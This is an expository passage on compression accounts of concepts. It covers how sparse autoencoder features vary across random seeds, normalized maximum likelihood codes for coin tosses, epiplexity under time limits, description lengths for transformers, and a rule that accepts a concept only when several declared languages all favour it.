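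Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders repeatedly on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that determines a network's initial settings. They counted a feature as shared if two measures of similarity both gave it the same close counterpart in the other network's dictionary, or set of learned features. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for a small language model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. With nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

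Some of the missing features were easy to understand. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. A person who examined only the first dictionary might have concluded that the language model had a concept of such citations, but the second gave no sign of one.

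The most frequent features appeared in all nine dictionaries and the rarest in only one, but many unshared features occurred more often than the average shared one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a clearer relation between frequency and stability in 96 dictionaries for another small model, GPT-2. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. The stable features were active on 0.44 percent of the text on average, and the unstable ones on 0.18 percent.

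Even the unstable features had many instances. Each dictionary was trained on a billion words or word fragments, so a feature active on 0.18 percent of them would have occurred about 1.8 million times. With ten times as much data, about 8 percent of features were still unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same information. Directions in a flat field can be given using north and east, or equally well using north-east and north-west. Two dictionaries can likewise describe the same range of states with different features. The unstable features in different dictionaries largely covered the same range. The researchers also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Retrained networks recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature they learned for the plane reappeared only about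 a quarter of the time. This shows that dividing the same information differently can produce unstable features, but not that it accounts for all of them. Where it does, more data of the same kind would not help.

Agreement also depends on how the network limits the number of features it uses. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high agreement used smaller dictionaries and a penalty on total activity, whereas most of their own networks used a fixed number of features at a time. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, networks with such a penalty had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the model's activity less accurately.

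Changing the seed is a weaker change than switching description languages, because the retrained networks have the same structure, data and measure of success and differ only in their starting points. Their disagreement shows that learners with identical data and an identical standard can still learn different concepts, at least when they search imperfectly. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many places where training can settle without finding the best possible dictionary. These results don't show that ideal learners would disagree, because an ideal learner would compare all the dictionaries and choose the best. But if several dictionaries score almost equally well, a small change in how a learner measures length could change which one is best.

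## What can a compression account say when the data are too few?

Statisticians routinely apply description length to small samples, using a stated class of models instead of a universal language. Other researchers keep the universal language but limit how long a program may run. A more cautious option is to measure description length in several languages and accept a concept only if all of them favour it.

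### A class of models in place of a language

Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978, later defined the *stochastic complexity* of data as the shortest code length achievable using a given class of models. Grünwald describes it as a scaled-down version of Kolmogorov complexity in which the class of models replaces the programming language. For example, a class might contain a model for every possible bias of a coin, from always landing tails to always landing heads.

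A two-part code has to specify one member of the class, such as the coin with a 90 percent chance of heads, and Grünwald objected that no code for doing this is the natural one. *Refined* minimum description length represents the whole class by a single probability distribution, so it doesn't have to specify a member. The data's code length is the negative logarithm of their probability under that distribution. Grünwald and Roos call the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution perhaps the most fundamental choice in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019).

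To construct it, take each possible data set x, find the member of the class that makes x most probable, and call that probability P̂(x). For a particular sequence of nine heads and one tail, the best coin has a 90 percent chance of heads, and P̂(x) is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 4.7 bits. These probabilities cannot all belong to one code, because each data set has its own best coin and the total exceeds 1. The NML distribution divides by that total:

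P_NML(x) = P̂(x) / Σ_y P̂(y)

The division adds the same number of bits, the logarithm of the sum, to every data set of a given size. For ten tosses, we can group the sequences by their number of heads, k:

Σ_k C(10, k) · (k/10)^k · ((10 − k)/10)^(10−k) ≈ 4.66

Here C(10, k) is the number of sequences with k heads, and 0⁰ counts as 1. The all-heads and all-tails sequences contribute 1 each, while the 252 sequences with five heads contribute only about 0.25 in total. The logarithm of 4.66 is about 2.2 bits, so not knowing the bias in advance adds that much to the code length.

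| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 bits | 12.2 bits |
| 7 | 10 bits | 11.0 bits |
| 8 | 10 bits | 9.4 bits |
| 9 | 10 bits | 6.9 bits |
| 10 | 10 bits | 2.2 bits |

Eight heads are enough to favour the unknown bias, and the calculation doesn't use a programming language. The result is also the same whether we express the bias as a probability or as betting odds, since the class contains the same coins either way. Grünwald and Roos explain that no other distribution has a smaller worst-case excess over the best-fitting member. This excess grows slowly, to about 5.3 bits for 1,000 tosses.

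### Who chooses the class?

The table compares only two classes. Suppose the tosses alternate perfectly, HTHTHTHTHT. The fair coin needs 10 bits and the coin of unknown bias 12.2, so a statistician with only these classes would conclude that the coin is fair. A third class, in which each toss differs from the one before with some unknown probability, needs about 3.2 bits, one for the first toss and about 2.2 for the nine changes. Grünwald concedes that after finding the best polynomial for some data, a statistician may discover that a completely different class, such as neural networks, compresses them better.

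The statistician could add more classes, but must then weigh them against each other. Grünwald and Roos give each class a weight π and add −log π to its code length. Equal weights are reasonable for a short list. For a long or infinite list, they suggest designing a code for the classes, but that code raises the same problem as the code for hypotheses.

Goodman's riddle shows how much can depend on the weights. A "grue" coin lands heads with some unknown probability for the first ten tosses and tails with that same probability afterwards. After ten heads, the class of grue coins and the class of ordinary coins have the same code length, 2.2 bits, because they contain the same distributions over the first ten tosses. Yet the ordinary class leads us to expect heads next, and the grue class leads us to expect tails. Most people would rightly leave the grue coins off the list, but nothing in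 the ten tosses or the NML formula justifies doing so.

Some classes require a further choice. If we model the weights of avocados with normal distributions of unknown mean, the sum over possible data is infinite and the NML distribution does not exist. The usual remedy is a *luckiness function*, which favours some members of the class and so determines which data get short codes when the sample is small. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) points out that a complexity measured this way varies with the function the user picks, and looks for an optimality criterion to choose the function instead. Grünwald and Roos recommend a default in which the first few observations determine the function and the code covers only the rest. Even if one observation is enough, the code covers only half the data when we have weighed two avocados.

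Refined codes solve the small-sample problem for a statistician who already knows the few candidate classes, but a compression account of abstraction must also specify which concepts should be candidates.

### An observer with limited time

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues keep the universal machine but admit only programs that finish within a time limit T. Among these, they look for the program P that minimises

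|P| + the expected value of log₂ 1/P(X),

where X is a random data set and P(X) the probability that the program gives it. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of X, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. This is a two-part code with a deadline, and epiplexity is the length of its model part.

The deadline matters because some concepts are useful only to an observer with limited time. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells changes according to a few fixed rules, and patterns such as "gliders" emerge that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited time can simulate the grid cell by cell and doesn't need the concept of a glider, but one with little time can still predict a good deal by learning how gliders behave. "Avocado" may be a concept of this sort, useful to people because they cannot simulate the fruit's molecules.

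The time limit also changes what counts as noise and what counts as structure. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is low, since the seed and the generator are enough to reproduce it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the string's entropy is nearly its full length and its epiplexity is at most a constant plus a negligible term. They also prove that, if one-way functions exist, some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, which they call a very modest amount of structure. When data about a concept are scarce, an unspecified constant could be larger than either quantity.

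Fixing a time limit does not remove the machine constant, and it makes the set of allowed programs depend on the machine too. A program translated from U to V carries an interpreter, which makes it longer and slower, so a program that meets the time limit on U may miss it on V. Epiplexity can also change sharply when two programs nearly tie. Suppose the best program takes 100 bits and leaves 400 for the data, a total of 500, and the runner-up takes 20 and leaves 481, a total of 501. A language that shortens only the runner-up, by two bits, makes it the best program and reduces the epiplexity from 100 bits to 18.

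### Measuring epiplexity on real data

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. For the simpler estimate, they add up how much worse the network predicted each new batch of training data than the finished network would have. For the more rigorous one, they train a second network on synthetic data from the first and count the bits needed to send those data to someone who has a copy of the second network at each stage of its training. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two mostly rank data sets in the same order.

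In one experiment, three programs of almost the same length produced very different amounts of learnable structure. The programs were cellular automata, each of which updates a row of 64 cells by a fixed rule that sets a cell's next value from its own value and its two neighbours'. The network had to predict the row 48 steps after a random starting row, with 100 million tokens of data for each rule. It learned rule 15 quickly, which indicates little structure and little noise. It made no progress on rule 30, whose output was all noise to it. On rule 54 it kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

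These results support the idea behind the measure, but both estimates leave out the bits needed to specify the network's design, its initial settings and the training procedure. This omission is harmless with 100 million tokens, but with ten avocados the omitted part would be most of the description. That part also serves as a description language, since a network's design determines which patterns it can learn using few bits.

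Even with one kind of network, the estimates depended on the format of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. With a large computing budget, putting the final position first gave higher estimates of both structure and noise. With a small budget, the difference disappeared.

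Later papers make some of these dependences explicit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures the model part under a stated coding convention. It also treats a benchmark's specification as including the choice of which structure counts, because complex domains may have no unique, objective answer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. A computing budget is a fact about the observer, so it is better for concepts to depend on that than on the syntax of a programming language. However, fixing the budget does not remove the dependence on syntax.

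### Description lengths for transformers

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) ask how to measure the description length of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. A code for its weights needs a prior, and different priors give shorter codes to different networks. They prove that some priors are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that as the network gets more layers and a longer context, the shortest total description of any data set comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code could achieve.

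The proof by Shaw and colleagues turns the transformer into an interpreter. A compiler sets most of the weights so that the network imitates a chosen universal Turing machine, which reads its program from extra tokens placed before the input. Under the prior, the network's description is then as long as that program. As with the machine constant, the theorem sets no limit on the additive constant, and Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is not enough for real networks and data, which are finite. They recommend general, flexible priors that are not built around one Turing machine, and they call this criterion informal.

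One such prior shortens the description when many weights cluster around a few values. It was tested on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit the data only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Shortest description | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
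| Set by hand | Shortest description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the weights that capture the real rule, but training from a random start never found them or anything nearly as short. The search failed in the same way in a smaller network with a simpler task, and Shaw and colleagues suspect that the prior settled too early on a single cluster. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) reports a related obstacle for epiplexity: neither of the two estimates naturally gives a signal that takes little compute and can train a network directly. A learner may therefore miss the concept in the shortest description even when everyone agrees on the language.

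The choice of language can also determine whether a learner with few data has a small concept. In Python, `sum(x)%2` computes parity in eight characters, or 64 bits, compared with 870 bits for the hand-set transformer. Without the rule, the label of each random string is unpredictable and takes one bit to record. Stating the rule therefore shortens the record from the 65th label in Python, but only from about the 871st with the transformer. A learner with 300 labelled strings would have the concept of parity in Python but not in the transformer's language, unless a much shorter set of weights exists.

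### Accepting a concept only if every language favours it

With 300 strings, the data may not settle the choice between two candidates. We can allow for this by fixing a finite list of languages before looking at the data, computing the difference between the candidates' total lengths in each language, and accepting a candidate only if its total is shorter in all of them. If the sign of the difference varies across languages, the comparison stays undecided.

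Writing ℓᵢ(A) for the length of A's statement in language i, A passes against B when

bits that A saves on the data > the largest value of ℓᵢ(A) − ℓᵢ(B).

The right-hand side is the worst handicap that A has in any declared language. It replaces c + c′, which is usually much larger.

A market stall has 25 avocados and four durians. For each kind of fruit, the alternative to a concept is a plain list of properties, which needs no statement. The concept "avocado" saves 12 bits per avocado, or 300 in total, and "durian" saves 20 bits per durian, or 80 in total. The statement lengths are invented.

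| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating "avocado" | 60 | 100 | 260 | |
| Margin with 25 avocados | +240 | +200 | +40 | accepted |
| Stating "durian" | 70 | 50 | 240 | |
| Margin with 4 durians | +10 | +30 | −160 | undecided |

"Durian" would pass at the 13th fruit, when the saving reaches 260 bits. Anyone who uses one of the three languages can check both verdicts and get the same answers, which is not possible with a single-language account.

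This works only if the lengths can be computed. Kolpakov observes that a selection method someone can run must fix a machine, or at least a code with explicit lengths. If there are finitely many candidates and each can be scored exactly, trying them all identifies the best one, whereas an open-ended search through programs generally cannot. The rule is therefore easiest to apply with restricted codes, which means that somebody has also chosen the candidates.

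Its main drawback is that it leaves many rare concepts undecided. If some declared language needs 400 bits to state a concept that saves 12 bits per instance, the concept cannot pass before its 34th instance. A concept with two or three instances passes only if each carries a lot of information, like the two detailed records that shared 20,000 bits.

A learner who has to predict what the next durian will be like can't wait for nine more, but can average the three languages with equal weight. For any statement, the average needs at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits more than the best of the three, so "durian" takes less than 52 bits and the concept is worth having. Averaging is a sensible way to predict, but it is nearly as lenient as the most favourable language. It also amounts to choosing a fourth language, so it can't replace the agreement the rule requires.

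The verdicts also depend on which languages we admit. Adding a language can turn an accepted concept into an undecided one, but never the reverse. If we admitted every additively optimal language, no concept would pass against a plain list, because someone can always design a language that makes the concept's statement as long as they like. With only one language, nearly every comparison would have a verdict, but it would depend on our arbitrary choice of language.

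Declaring the list before seeing the data does not tell us whether Language 3 belongs on it. Without Language 3, "durian" passes with four fruits. Language 3 needs several times as many bits as the others for both fruits, which could be a reason to exclude it, but it might give the shortest descriptions of the three for grammar or music. The most defensible list may be the languages that the people in a particular dispute already use. Their agreement would then be real, though a newcomer with another language could undo it without any new data.
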